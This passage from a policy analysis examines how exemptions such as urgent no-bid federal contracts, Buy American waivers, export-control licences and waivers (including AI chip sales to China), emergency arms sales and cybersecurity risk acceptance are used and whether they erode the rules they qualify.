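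An exemption that later weakens a rule can also be the reason the rule passed. Exempting 40 percent of cases is a large loss compared with full coverage, but if the legislature would have passed nothing without the exemption, the rule still protects the other 60 percent, which would otherwise have had no protection. Waiver logs don't show whether the rule would have passed without the exemption. Better evidence comes from the drafting history, including earlier bills that failed and which legislators changed their votes once the exemption was added.

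## Urgent need as an exemption in government purchasing

US federal purchasing is a good test of these predictions because agencies must record what they spend under each exemption, and auditors have checked those records against the contract files. The exemption that lets an agency skip competitive bidding when its need is urgent is about the closest thing in purchasing law to an exemption for critical operations.

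### Open competition and the urgency exemption

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires federal agencies to let every responsible supplier bid for a contract, whether they are hiring embassy guards or buying AI, as defense agencies now do. The Act has seven exceptions, including national security, work that only one supplier can do, and "unusual and compelling urgency". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026), contracts awarded without competition made up 31 to 38 percent of contract spending each fiscal year from 2015 to 2025. Urgency accounted for only about $4 billion of the $793 billion that agencies committed in fiscal 2025, or half a percent, based on figures in Legis1, a site that reports on Congress.

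The trigger is that the government "would be seriously injured, financially or otherwise" if the agency had to open the contract to everyone. Neither Congress nor the regulators have defined urgency any further, and an agency doesn't need an official declaration of emergency to claim it. The conditions around the trigger are much more exact. In the current text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government publishes as *FAR Overhaul*, they are as follows:

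- An agency may not use the exemption because it failed to plan.
- It must still seek offers from as many suppliers as is practicable.
- It must justify the award in writing and publish the justification within 30 days. It may write the justification after signing the contract if writing it first would cause unreasonable delay.
- The approver's rank rises with the contract's value. The contracting officer can approve up to $900,000, and the agency's competition advocate, whose job is to promote open bidding, up to $20 million. The head of the purchasing office can approve up to $90 million, or $150 million at the Department of Defense, NASA and the Coast Guard. Anything larger goes to the agency's senior procurement executive.
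- The contract may last only as long as the urgent work and the search for a competitive replacement require. It may not exceed one year unless the head of the agency determines that circumstances are exceptional.

These approvers all work for the agency that wants the contract, so the main outside check comes from rival firms, which can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal spending. When the National Institutes of Health gave one company a three-month computing order without bids, its competitor DLH argued that the agency's own poor planning had caused the urgency. GAO denied the claim.

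### The first audit

In 2012 Congress told GAO to examine how the Departments of Defense and State and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) used the exemption. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2014) analyzed three years of spending from the federal contracts database, excluding awards below $150,000, and reviewed the files on 62 contracts recorded as urgent. GAO chose large contracts covering a mix of goods and services, so the sample does not represent urgent contracts in general.

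| Agency | Urgent spending, fiscal 2010–2012 | Share of the agency's non-competed spending |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | $12.5 billion | about 3% |
| State | $582 million | 12.5% |
| USAID | about $20 million | under 1% |

Spending at Defense and USAID hardly changed over the three years. At State it rose from $24 million to $301 million in one year, but three contracts made up more than three-quarters of the $301 million, two of them for guards at the embassies in Iraq and Afghanistan. Because three contracts can change the total this much, it is hard to tell from the total whether officials were lowering their standards.

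The files also showed that 28 of the 62 contracts had been wrongly recorded as using the urgency exemption. Twenty of these were small purchases under simplified procedures, which require less paperwork. When staff selected "only one source" as the way they had sought offers, the database blocked them from giving simplified purchasing as the reason for not opening the contract to competition, so they often chose urgency instead. The three agencies recorded 13,040 contracts under $150,000 as urgent, worth only $284 million in total. A count of urgent contracts would therefore be badly inflated, but the dollar totals are probably not far off.

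Of the 34 contracts that really were urgent, 16 met combat needs such as surveillance airships and protection against roadside bombs. Another 12 were "bridge" contracts, which keep a service going until the agency can award a competitive one. They lasted 11 months on average, and ten of the 12 went to a firm that already had the work. Outside checks on contract awards sometimes created the need for a bridge. The State Department held a competition to run its Baghdad embassy compound and chose a winner three months early, but a competitor's protest froze the new contract. The department then gave the existing contractor a six-month bridge worth $38 million.

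Most justifications seemed reasonable as written, and 23 of the 34 gave a figure for the money or time that a competition would take. The others were vaguer. One, for telecommunications at a meeting of foreign leaders, stressed the supplier's experience without explaining what harm a delay would do. Defense Department officials signed four justifications between 58 and 314 days after the award. In one of these cases, the Army published its justification for a three-month satellite contract 90 days after the contract ended.

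Even when an urgent need is real, the exemption may do nothing to meet it. In 2010 the Air Force wanted a surveillance airship called Blue Devil Block 2. Its research laboratory thought a 24-month schedule was unrealistic and proposed a competition with delivery in 34 months. The Secretary of Defense declared the need urgent and set a 13-month target, and the Air Force signed an $86 million contract without bids. It cancelled the project in June 2012, after spending more than $149 million, and never got a usable airship.

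### Extending a one-year contract

Ten of the 34 contracts ran longer than a year, and the head of the agency had not made the required determination for any of them. Two were already too long when officials signed them. Officials extended the other eight later, reasoning that each change was a separate action and so the total length did not matter. For four of the eight, they did nothing beyond modifying the contract. The first award needed a written justification but the extension did not, which is the pattern we would expect for renewals if the erosion argument is right.

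Approval levels had the same weakness. A Navy contract for training on a surveillance system began at $30 million and grew to $109 million. Cost overruns accounted for part of the growth, but $48 million came from four additions of $12 million each, each below the $12.5 million limit on what a competition advocate could approve at the time. A contract that started at $109 million would have gone to the senior procurement executive for approval. GAO does not allege that anyone chose those sums to avoid scrutiny, but Air Force officials told the auditors that contracting officers were splitting purchases among several justifications that needed only lower-level approval.

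The clearest example of dependence is an Army surveillance balloon, the Persistent Threat Detection System. From 2004 the Army awarded six urgent contracts for it to the same company. By 2011 it had identified six firms capable of supplying the balloon, but decided that only the existing supplier could deliver in time. The senior procurement executive approved one of that year's awards nearly a year late, on condition that the Army open all future related purchases to competition. By then the Army had already made the next urgent award. It later gave the company a three-year, $306 million contract under the exception for purchases that only one supplier can fulfill, because the government did not own the technical data a rival would need. Army officials said that competition was hard to plan because each requirement was short-term. Each decision may have been defensible when it was made,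 but after ten years these decisions had left the Army with no other supplier.

GAO recommended clearer rules, and regulators responded quickly. In December 2014 they proposed requiring a separate determination of exceptional circumstances for any change that extended an urgent contract past one year (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2014). The final rule adopted that requirement. The Defense Department told contracting officers to notify management when an urgent contract grew beyond its original value, and the State Department began requiring higher approval when the running total crossed a threshold.

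### Homeland Security before and during the pandemic

The second audit, GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2022), covered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles disasters, borders and airport security. The department's urgent spending rose eighteenfold in four years.

| Fiscal year | Urgent spending | Share of non-competed spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $75 million | 2% |
| 2017 | $148 million | 3% |
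| 2018 | $487 million | 10% |
| 2019 | $548 million | 11% |
| 2020 | $1,349 million | 26% |

Most of the rise is consistent with the department having faced more emergencies, though the figures also look like exemption creep. Hurricanes and oil spills drove the increase in 2018, and a surge in arrivals at the Mexican border contributed to the one in 2019. About $1.1 billion of the 2020 total went to COVID-19, mainly for medical supplies. Without that spending, the urgent total would have fallen by half that year, to $271 million. If officials had just become used to calling purchases urgent, the non-pandemic figure would probably have stayed near its 2019 level. The $271 million was still more than three times the 2016 figure, though 2016 may have been an unusually quiet year.

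GAO also found that agencies cited an unexpected event for all 18 urgent awards it reviewed. An agency has to claim something of the kind to use the exemption, so the files would probably look much the same whether or not standards had slipped. The sample excluded COVID-19 contracts and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which awarded most of them. Twelve of the 18 awards kept an existing service running, mostly after a protest or the sudden end of an earlier contract. Protests are common enough that an agency could allow time for them, so some of these events seem less unexpected than the agencies claimed.

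Recording errors were still common. Of the 33 contracts GAO first selected, 15 (45 percent) turned out not to be urgent, the same proportion as in 2014. *FEMA Did Not Always Accurately Report COVID-19 Contract Actions* (2021), an audit by the DHS inspector general, found reporting errors at FEMA too. Again the errors affected the number of contracts recorded as urgent more than their dollar value, since small purchases made up only about 5 percent of the dollars recorded as urgent.

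Eleven of the 18 awards were subject to the one-year limit, and officials extended four of them beyond it. For three of the four, they wrote a new justification under a different exception, so the limit on urgent contracts no longer applied. The tighter rule may have pushed officials toward an easier route, but three contracts are too few to establish that, and the Army had used the same method in 2011, before the rule changed. Eleven awards, not the same eleven, ended up costing more than the approved estimate, and for eight of these nobody revised the justification. A contract for training services went from $677,000 to $4.4 million, and officials remembered somebody approving the increase but could find no record of the approval.

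DHS carried out all three of GAO's recommendations within months. It reminded staff how to code contracts and to keep the letters appointing contract monitors, and told them to consult lawyers about any increase above 20 percent. These were sensible improvements to the paperwork, but they did not narrow what the department could call urgent.

### After the pandemic

Government-wide urgent spending peaked at $40.8 billion in fiscal 2021, mostly on the pandemic. By 2023 it had returned to its earlier level of roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Legis1's account of the Congressional Research Service's figures. This is strong evidence that emergency exemptions can recede. Outside auditors also found that DHS's non-competed contracts complied with the rules in fiscal 2022 (HSToday) and fiscal 2023 (DHS OIG, 2024).

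In the first half of fiscal 2026, from October 2025 to March 2026, agencies committed $18.4 billion under the exemption, more than four times the total for all of the previous year. DHS committed $16.9 billion of that, about twelve times what it spent on urgent contracts in all of fiscal 2020.

A looser rule did not cause the jump. In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the purchasing regulation in plain language, and agencies started using the new section on competition that June. The section still bars agencies from citing poor planning as a reason to skip competition, limits urgent contracts to one year and requires a separate determination to extend them. The Congressional Research Service found no substantive change to the exceptions, probably because Congress wrote them into statute. The rewrite has not yet gone through formal rule-making, so its wording could still change.

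Emergencies explain less of this rise than of the earlier ones. President Trump declared an emergency at the border in January 2025, and the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the policy, argues that the declaration let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) largely stop putting its contracts out to competitive bidding. Arab News' *ICE is using no-bid contracts, boosting big firms* reported that the agency cited "compelling urgency" for thousands of new detention beds. The agency's claim has some merit, because high-value competitive purchases at the Department of Defense took an average of 322 days from the request for bids to the award, and a government that wants to detain many more people within months cannot wait that long. But unlike the urgent needs that follow a hurricane, the demand for beds came from the government's own decision to detain more people.

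One case comes close to what the bar on poor planning is supposed to prevent. The Department of Veterans Affairs had processed medical claims for ICE detainees since 2002. In October 2025 the administration abruptly ended this work. ICE then called the lack of a payment system "an absolute emergency" and awarded almost $89 million in urgent contracts to replace the department, but the main contractor did not start work until March, according to New Lines' *The Questions Facing Kristi Noem and ICE*. The same investigation put ICE's urgent awards at about $241 million in the administration's first year, compared with $149 million over the previous four years. But ICE's awards can account for only a small part of the $16.9 billion.

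DHS also used the exemption for an advertising campaign. It published no advance notice of the contract, although the law firm Ward & Berry thinks none of the grounds for skipping notice applied. Two senators, Welch and Blumenthal (2026), asked the inspector general about the department's $220 million in media contracts, which they said Kristi Noem, then its secretary, had approved under her "national emergency authority". Axios' *The last holdouts at Noem's DHS* (2026) describes how Noem was meanwhile reviewing every contract above $100,000 in person. That approval rule was far stricter than the regulation's, but a senior official's approval is a weak safeguard when that official also wants the contract.

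The inspector general told Congress in March 2026 that DHS had "systematically obstructed" the office's work, and by June was auditing every contract the department had awarded without full competition in fiscal 2025. Until those audits finish, nobody outside the department can say how much of the increase met the test of serious injury. The increase is the best evidence of exemption creep in this record, but it covers six months and comes almost entirely from one department. It also doesn't resemble the slow drift that the erosion argument describes, because urgent spending had been back at its normal level for about three years before that department began using the same wording far more freely.

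### Buy American waivers

The Buy American Act of 1933 requires agencies to buy domestic products, with exceptions for goods that American firms do not make in sufficient quantity or sell at a reasonable price. Trade agreements also waive this requirement for many goods. Agencies mostly applied these exceptions themselves until January 2021, when President Biden set up a Made in America Office in the White House budget office to review proposed waivers. Later that year, Congress added a public website and a 15-day comment period in which a manufacturer can point out that it makes the product. An agency with an urgent need can skip both the comment period and the office's decision, but must report the waiver within 30 days of awarding the contract.

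Agencies have rarely used this faster route. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2023) reports that by June 2023 the website and the agency pages linked to it listed 745 proposed and final waivers. Of these, 638 were for goods that agencies could not find in the United States, and only 24 were for urgent purchases. More than half of the waivers were for laboratory equipment and supplies. Part of the gap may exist because the website began accepting reports of unavailable goods in November 2021, before it could handle some other types of waiver.

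Central review may not explain this restraint, because foreign goods were already a small share of purchases. In fiscal 2017, more than three years before the office existed, they made up less than 5 percent of spending on products that the Act might cover, or about $7.8 billion, according to GAO's *Buy American Act* (2018). The true share may have been higher, because agencies had misrecorded the waiver or exception on six of the 38 contracts that GAO checked.

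The public list of waivers has gaps where it would be most useful. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the military, discovered that in 2022 it had awarded 15 contracts that needed waivers without sending them for review or public comment. When it reported the mistake, the budget office replied that it did not accept waivers after an award, so the website omitted the 15 cases that had broken the procedure. Agencies also had no way to report foreign goods they bought because American ones cost too much, and the website lacked the audit results that Congress had required.

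GAO made nine recommendations about the website, and agencies have carried out three. The budget office said in September 2025 that it planned no further action on four of the others. The last two are for the budget office to agree on the site's future with the General Services Administration, which runs it. That work was on hold in January 2026 while the administration discussed changes to the program. A 2018 recommendation that the budget office improve training and the contracts database was still open in August 2025. Central review and publication probably do more to expose weak claims than a justification filed inside the agency, but they need upkeep, and in 2023 the Made in America Office had 12 people, nine of them on loan from other agencies.

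### Which measures moved

Of the five measures set out earlier, only the rate of use can be tracked over time, and only in dollars. The rate for urgent contracts rose with the pandemic, fell back, and rose again in late 2025. Buy American waivers can't be tracked in the same way because the 2017 figure is a dollar amount and the 2023 figure is a number of waivers.

It is harder to judge how long urgent contracts last. In the first audit, 10 of 34 urgent contracts (29 percent) outlasted the one-year limit, compared with 4 of 11 (36 percent) in the second. The difference isn't meaningful because the samples are small and come from different departments. The renewal rate is unknown, partly because an agency can continue an urgent contract under another exception, and the contract then no longer counts as urgent.

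The refusal rate is missing because auditors sampled only contracts that agencies had awarded, which would exclude any request that an approver turned down. Coverage loss is also unknown, because neither urgency audit estimated how much more the government paid for lack of competition. The share of spending is only a rough substitute, because a fixed-price order for hot meals after a hurricane exposes taxpayers to much less risk than a contract for an airship that nobody has built yet.

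## National interest as an exemption in export controls

Refusals are somewhat better documented for export controls than for urgent contracts, because figures on rejected licence applications occasionally become public. Researchers have also traced one waiver back to its first use in 2010. The triggers for exemptions are very broad, as an official usually has to find only that an export serves the "national interest" or "national security".

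### Licences, licence exceptions and waivers

News that the US government has "allowed" a sensitive export can refer to any of three legal acts.

An American firm that wants to ship a controlled chip abroad applies for a licence, which is permission for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls goods with both civilian and military uses, decides on applications under a published policy. The policy is to weigh each case for some buyers and to presume denial for others.

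A licence exception covers a whole class of exports, so exporters don't have to apply for a licence. BIS's scheme for "validated end-users" works in much the same way, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS was extending it to foreign data centers. BIS vets the operator, which may have to describe its customers and security, and the host government gives assurances about the technology. American exporters can then supply the operator without applying for a licence.

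A waiver lets the president lift a statutory ban for a particular government, so that it can receive weapons even though Congress decided that governments of its kind should get none.

A high approval rate for licences is weak evidence of erosion, because getting a licence is closer to passing the rule's test than to escaping it. Suppose companies want to make 100 exports but don't apply for 60 of them because they expect a refusal. If BIS approves 36 of the other 40, its approval rate is 90 percent, yet the control has stopped 64 of the 100 exports, and BIS may have attached conditions to the rest. A high approval rate is stronger evidence of erosion where the policy is to presume denial, since approvals are then supposed to be unusual.

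Every waiver of a statutory ban departs from what Congress decided. If presidents waive the ban for nearly everything it would have stopped, it has little effect, however good their reasons. But a high waiver rate doesn't prove that standards have slipped, because Congress may have intended a "big waiver", meaning a broad power to set the ban aside.

### Huawei after the 2019 listing

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List. American suppliers then needed a licence to send it almost anything, and the department's stated policy was to presume denial. Within days the department issued a "temporary general license", in effect a licence exception. For 90 days, phone companies could keep existing Huawei networks running and existing handsets updated without applying for a licence. The main beneficiaries in the United States were small rural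 carriers that had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap.

The department extended this permission five times before letting it lapse in August 2020, after about fifteen months. It kept only a narrow permission for security research. An observer that June would have seen a renewal at every deadline and concluded that the permission was not really temporary. By August, Congress had set up a program to reimburse small carriers for replacing the equipment, though it did not provide the money until December. The repeated renewals are what the erosion argument predicts, but the protective theory better explains why they ended.

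Individual licences involved far more money. From November 2020 to April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion, according to department figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in October 2021. This was 69 percent of the applications it decided. Officials had called Huawei a security threat, but by then the department was approving many sales of older technology, such as chips for 4G phones, while refusing 5G. A licence also only permits shipment, and suppliers do not always ship the full amount. The figures could therefore reflect either a deliberate distinction between technologies or lax licensing.

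By early 2023 the department had largely stopped approving new licences for Huawei. In 2024 it revoked existing ones, including licences held by Intel and Qualcomm, after Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor and Republicans in Congress protested. Publicity and pressure from legislators seem to have helped bring about the revocation, which neither Congress nor a court had ordered.

### Waivers for governments that use child soldiers

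The Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008 bars certain arms sales and military aid to governments that use child soldiers or support armed groups that do. The State Department lists these governments each year, and the ban applies in the following fiscal year. The law was meant to use arms sales and aid as leverage to give governments a reason to stop, according to *Waiving Away the Problem*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that tracks the law.

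The president can waive all or part of the ban in the national interest. The Obama administration defended its first waivers with a different argument, that the United States would have more influence over armies it continued to train. Critics reply that a government that expects a waiver every year has little reason to change.

| Year of list | Countries listed | Waived in full or part | No waiver |
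|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2019 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 2020 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 2022 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The 2019 row comes from Common Dreams' *For 9th Straight Year, US Grants Waivers* (2019). For 2020, the Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that President Trump had waived the ban for all but five countries. The 2022 row takes its list from the Congressional Research Service's *Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2022) and its count of refusals from Air Force Times' *US cuts military funding to 7 countries for use of child soldiers* (2022). In 2021, which is missing from the table, the list reached 15 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

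The share of listed countries receiving waivers hardly changed for a decade, from about two-thirds in 2010 to 64 percent in both 2019 and 2020, then fell to 42 percent in 2022. The exemption looks much broader when measured in dollars. Stimson Center's *Data and Trends* estimates that over 14 years presidents waived restrictions on more than $7 billion in arms sales and aid, about 97 percent of everything the law covered. Even in 2022, when a record number of countries got no waiver, listed countries were due to receive more than $230 million in military funding, according to a Human Rights Watch estimate reported by Air Force Times.

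The two measures differ so much because the governments without waivers were mostly ones to which the United States had little to sell or give. In the extreme case, Syria, no president has ever waived the ban, and the Stimson Center (2023) calculated that this blocked $90 million of peacekeeping assistance over eleven fiscal years. If the $7 billion is 97 percent of the total, the ban stopped only a little over $200 million, and Syria would account for around two-fifths of that. The money figures are partly estimates, because the Stimson Center (2026) uses actual spending up to fiscal 2022 and estimated or requested amounts after that.

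The sums also grew. Stimson Center's *U.S. Child Soldiers Prevention Act*, a review of the first five years, put the total at nearly $1 billion, or under $200 million a year. The remaining $6 billion or so averages more than $600 million a year over the following years. This doesn't establish creep, since one big arms buyer joining the list can raise the total even if the president applies the same standard.

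Afghanistan, Mali and South Sudan all had waivers in 2019 and none in 2022, so waivers are not always permanent. These changes are weaker evidence that the law was working as intended. The Taliban had taken over Afghanistan in 2021 and soldiers had seized power in Mali, so Washington probably had less reason to arm those governments, whatever they did about child soldiers.

The law now requires the president to certify to Congress that a government receiving a waiver is taking steps to stop using child soldiers. President Trump certified this for all nine countries that got a waiver in 2020. Congress receives the certification but doesn't vote on it, so it could cancel a waiver only by passing another law. At times, officials below the president have also approved waivers. The Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker* records that the Secretary of State granted Mali's partial waiver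 in 2021 under authority delegated by the president.

An administration can avoid the waiver process by leaving a country off the list, which amounts to reclassification. In 2017 the State Department omitted Afghanistan, Burma and Iraq, despite other reports that they had recruited or used child soldiers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the omission reportedly led to an internal protest through the department's dissent channel. Later lists included all three countries.

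Congress now gets its information late as well. The department had to publish the 2025 list by 30 June 2025 but released it on 19 February 2026. The waiver decisions were due by the end of September 2025 and had still not appeared when the Stimson Center reported the delay.

### Emergency arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to formally notify Congress of other large arms sales 30 days before the government concludes them, or 15 days before for sales to NATO members and a few other close allies such as Israel and Japan. Congress can use that time to pass a resolution against the sale. The president can skip the wait by declaring that "an emergency exists" which requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. The sale then needs no approval afterwards and goes ahead unless Congress passes a law to stop it.

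The early cases in the following list come from Forum on the Arms Trade's *Examples of U.S. "Emergency" Arms Sales*, and most of the later ones come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026).

| Date | Buyers | What the emergency covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1979 | North Yemen | Fighter aircraft, tanks and troop carriers |
| May 1984 | Saudi Arabia | Stinger anti-aircraft missiles |
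| August 1990 | Saudi Arabia | Tanks and aircraft |
| May 2019 | Jordan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 22 transfers worth $8.1 billion |
| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023 | Israel | Tank and artillery shells, over $250 million in two sales |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Missile-system support, then three rocket launchers |
| February 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers |
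| 6 March 2026 | Israel | Bombs, nearly $660 million |
| 19 March 2026 | United Arab Emirates, Jordan, Kuwait | Missiles, radars and other equipment, at least $16.5 billion |
| 1 May 2026 | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait, United Arab Emirates | Missile defense and guided rockets, among other items, $8.6 billion |

The early part of the list is incomplete, because administrations also used the power for Israel and Kuwait before 2019. Still, its use has clearly grown. From 2019 to May 2026, secretaries of state from both parties declared emergencies on ten dates, in six of those eight years. The sales announced in spring 2026 totaled about $26 billion, more than three times the 2019 total.

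Even those figures may be too low. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* counted 11 packages worth over $23 billion in the second March declaration. Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) added up the May sales from public announcements. After those sales, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited a figure of more than $25 billion.

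Wars explain much of this. Russia had invaded Ukraine, Israel was fighting in Gaza, and by March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which was attacking Gulf states. Officials said these partners needed the weapons urgently. An ally under missile attack has a better claim to an emergency than almost anyone in the purchasing record.

The goods themselves are the best reason to doubt the emergency claims. Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane* found that nearly all the March announcements involved weapons that manufacturers had yet to build, although some of Israel's bombs would come from stock. The same was apparently true in May, when only one case contained items ready for immediate export, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin* (2026), from Rep. Gregory Meeks's office. Skipping a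 month of review can still be useful, because signing earlier may secure an earlier place in the factory's queue. But it is hard to see how a radar that will take years to deliver "requires the immediate sale", and this part of the growth looks like creep.

After the North Yemen sale in 1979, Congress began requiring a detailed justification each time a president used an emergency to bypass its review, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales to the Middle East* recounts. In March 1984, members objected to selling Stinger missiles to Saudi Arabia, and President Reagan withdrew the proposal. In May, he sold Stingers to Saudi Arabia as an emergency. The Iran–Iraq war had spread to Gulf shipping in the meantime, so the emergency was probably real, but bypassing Congress also ended a dispute he had been losing.

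Having to give a justification has not restrained presidents much. The Arms Control Association (2025) pointed out that Secretary of State Marco Rubio named no specific emergency when he announced the 2025 sale to Israel. According to each of the May 2026 announcements, which used similar language for every buyer, Rubio had provided a "detailed justification".

Congress has never reversed an arms sale by vote. It came closest in recent years after the 2019 declaration, when the Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers. The House passed three of them, President Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override him. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican who usually supported Trump, had warned about the precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Arms Sales to the Middle East*. Both later administrations used the same power.

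The emergency clause is only partly responsible for this weakness. Congress has never blocked a sale by resolution, even under the ordinary procedure. Giroti (2025), in *Made in the U.S.A*, argues that congressional oversight of arms sales has been eroding since the 1980s because the executive can proceed unless Congress passes a law. Formally, an emergency declaration therefore removes only a waiting period that Congress has never used successfully.

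In practice Congress also loses its chance to bargain. By long custom the State Department tells the relevant committees about a sale before the formal notice, and it generally waits if a member objects. This lets the department settle concerns confidentially, without embarrassing the buyer. Such pressure has changed sales. In 1986, for example, Reagan dropped the Stingers from another Saudi package while fighting to save the rest, and the Senate sustained his veto by a single vote. In May 2026, according to Meeks's office, the department did not give the committees this early notice for several of the largest sales. Measured by blocked sales, the bypass loses no coverage, but it removes the one stage at which legislators had some influence.

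### AI chips for China

AI chip exports are subject to licences rather than a statutory ban, so the administration can relax the control without waiving anything. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay within earlier limits. By July it was promising to grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Sharing revenue does not reduce the military risk, so this condition is closer to the unrelated conditions that worry Epstein than to a compensating safeguard.

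Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales on grounds of market share, arguing that Chinese developers who build on American chips will come to depend on them. Critics think the same chips will help China develop stronger military AI. BIS itself has described that danger, saying advanced computing power could support better weapons and coordinated cyber-espionage. The two sides disagree largely about whether selling chips delays Chinese competitors more than it helps Chinese AI developers, which approval figures can't show.

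In January 2026 the administration went further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. Exporters must certify that American customers will have enough supply. They must also have the chips tested by a third party in the United States and check who will use them, including remote users, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. These conditions could be strict in practice. But an H200 licence that would have been an unusual concession in December was an ordinary outcome of the rule by February, so a later audit for departures from policy would find none.

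BIS opened another gap in May 2025 when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with several new licence exceptions for trusted buyers. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the decision not to enforce it left an opening for Chinese companies to obtain chips through their operations in other countries.

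BIS closed the gap a year later, on 31 May 2026, with guidance that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had existed since 2023. If so, the exemption never existed, and BIS took a year to correct the misunderstanding. Nobody has established how many chips exporters shipped without a licence in that time. The guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also allowed legitimate data centers to keep operating, so it did not recover the chips that companies had already bought.

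Chinese firms could also rent computing power without importing a chip. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling access to computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data center in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company train models on chips that needed a licence for export to China. The advice worked as a scope exclusion, which probably mattered little in 2009 but became more important as cloud computing grew, even though the wording stayed the same.

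The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the exclusion on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. One that was already serving them has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case.

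"Significant" here means a total processing performance of at least 12 million, summed across a data center's chips. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so around 760 of them reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS adds together data centers that share their work over a network. Unconnected sites that are each below the threshold seem to remain outside the rule, but training a large model across them is harder.

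The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS considers likely places for diversion to China. It has two main exemptions:

- Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in those five countries without a licence, provided the exporter reports the transactions.
- Data centers do not need a licence to supply computing power for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security.

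The exemption for recommender systems will be harder to police than the one for American companies, which leaves a record because exporters must report. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so somebody has to check what a customer is running. A Chinese company with a large social network could also describe a lot of general AI research as work on recommendations. The rule relies heavily on data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, but a data center that depends on a customer's rent has little incentive to look closely.

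In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as consistent with its aim of promoting worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. It said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Politics probably affected the timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. As with Huawei, the executive tightened its own control while outsiders were watching, and could loosen that control in the same way. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

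## Accepted risk as an exemption in cybersecurity rules

An exemption from export controls usually needs the approval of a president or a senior official. In cybersecurity, a manager inside the organisation that runs a system can often grant one, and few people outside the organisation hear about it. The reason is usually practical rather than a matter of national security: a machine cannot do what the rule requires, or nobody can switch it off for long enough to fix it.

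### How organisations set a security rule aside

Suppose a hospital's policy is to install security updates within 30 days, but the maker of its body scanner has not approved the latest update for the scanner's computer. A manager can accept the risk by signing a statement that the hospital knows about the weakness and will keep using the scanner. Similarly, in US federal agencies, a senior official must authorise every system to operate and accept whatever risk remains. Accepting a risk in place of a required control amounts to a waiver, and the approver nearly always works for the organisation that wants the waiver.

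The manager can instead defer the fix under a remediation plan, which federal agencies call a "plan of action and milestones". The plan names the weakness, the person responsible and a deadline. In 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use only software whose makers attested to secure development practices. A maker that could not attest to a practice could offer a remediation plan, and the agency could ask OMB for an extension. A deadline adds little protection over simply accepting the risk unless there are consequences when the agency misses it.

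Emergencies need a faster kind of exemption. Many hospitals block staff from opening the records of patients they are not treating, but let them override the block, or "break the glass", by giving a reason. This is an emergency bypass because someone is supposed to check the log afterwards.

Systems that cannot go offline tend to receive exemptions of all these kinds. Installing an update often means restarting a machine, and a power grid's control room has to run around the clock. Much of the equipment was also designed before anyone expected an attacker to reach it. Yet these are the systems that attackers most want. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2024) describes an attack on a municipal water system in Pennsylvania that reached the devices regulating water pressure. It also says three US agencies warned in early 2024 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had entered the networks of energy,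 water, transport and communications organisations. The agencies thought the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment later.

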